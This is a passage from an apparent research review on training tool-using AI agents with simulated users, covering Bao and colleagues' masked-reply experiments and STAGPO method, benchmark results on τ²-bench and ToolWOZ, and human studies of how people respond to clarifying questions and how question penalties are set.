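People aren't always harder to serve than simulators. In Qian and colleagues' guessing game, the human players gave hints that helped the models. But these players were five computer science PhD students who knew the purpose of the experiment and had to judge each guess against a known answer, so they resemble game partners more than customers.

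### When part of the reply is missing

One possible remedy is to make the simulator less informative during training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this without changing what the simulated user knows or wants. They split each reply into sentences and replace some at random with the word "inaudible". The simulator still sees its own full reply, so it behaves like a person who thinks they have been clear.

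The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. "Masked" means each sentence had a 40 percent chance of being removed.

| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| GRPO, full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
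| GRPO, masked replies | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, masked replies | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Masking replies lowered every agent's success. Surprisingly, the agent handled masked replies no better after GRPO training on them than after training on full replies.

Asking more often did not help either. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked turn, but success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on full replies. The researchers also returned to points where a needed detail had disappeared and had the agent ask for it once. This recovered far more than having it ask after every masked turn. The agent had trouble recognizing what it lacked, and marked as missing about half of the details it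 had already received.

Bao and colleagues' own method, STAGPO, has the agent write a hidden note before each turn, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls returned. Training then groups turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation, and gives extra credit to turns that led to better results than the group's average. If the booking date is missing in several rollouts, for example, training compares the turn in which the agent asks for it with those in which the agent guesses. Ordinary GRPO compares only whole conversations, including ones in which the agent received the date.

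STAGPO's clearest gain, 6.7 points on masked ToolWOZ conversations, is only slightly more than the 6.1-point spread that Bao and colleagues found between three runs of the same configuration. STAGPO also started from a model that had imitated 33 of its own training dialogues, while the GRPO models in the table had no such preparation.

Real users leave things out for reasons that random masking doesn't capture. Someone who doesn't know an order number can't supply it when asked, whereas Bao and colleagues' simulator can always repeat the lost sentence. Real users are also less patient. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites stress tests in which agents' success rates changed greatly when users were slightly more impatient or less cooperative. It proposes generating many simulated users who share a goal but communicate differently, and selecting those whose conversations resemble real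 ones.

### How people respond to clarifying questions

Studies of search systems provide more direct evidence about people's reactions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looked for a target product by answering a system's questions. Most participants were positive about the system, but some of their answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers were to a few questions, and people who took longer made fewer mistakes. The error rate stayed stable as the conversation went on, so answering many questions did not noticeably make people careless.

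A wrong answer can be worse than none. Suppose one user in ten gives the wrong colour for the jacket. The agent's guess after the colour question is then right 45 percent of the time instead of 50, and the question's value falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If those users had said "I don't know" instead, the agent would have guessed among all four jackets and been right a quarter of the time in those cases, and the question's value would have been 0.45. A simulator that always answers truthfully therefore doesn't show which questions people answer reliably and which ones confuse them.

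The study's participants could answer questions but could not rephrase the search, filter the results or browse, as shoppers normally can. The researchers also told them which product to look for. Their willingness to answer may not carry over to a shop where typing a better query is easier than answering another question.

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, tried to predict which clarifying questions in search would satisfy users. They note that badly worded questions can frustrate and confuse people and make the system perform worse. Adding features such as a question's length and emotional tone improved the predictions of traditional classifiers by at least 45 percent. Satisfaction therefore depends partly on how the agent words a question, but a fixed penalty per question is the same however the question is worded.

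Extra questions can also harm the work itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that a coding agent's success often levelled off or fell as it asked more questions, because the extra replies added irrelevant or unusable text. They used a simulated user, so this harm is in addition to any annoyance a real developer would have felt.

These findings support penalizing an agent for asking questions, but they give little support for any particular size of penalty. The usual penalty of about 0.1 is a designer's choice, and it is the same for "Which year?" as for a request to find an old order number. CollabLLM's human study suggests that people will tolerate and even like questions, but its participants were paid and had to stay for at least eight exchanges.

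An outcome reward alone is unlikely to show how heavily to penalize an agent's questions. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, and how much effort answering took. The ratings were nearly the same whether the conversation had passed or failed τ-Bench's automatic check, so an agent trained only to pass that check would learn almost nothing about whether users felt it asked too many questions. Participants also judged 70.6 percent of the failed conversations successful.
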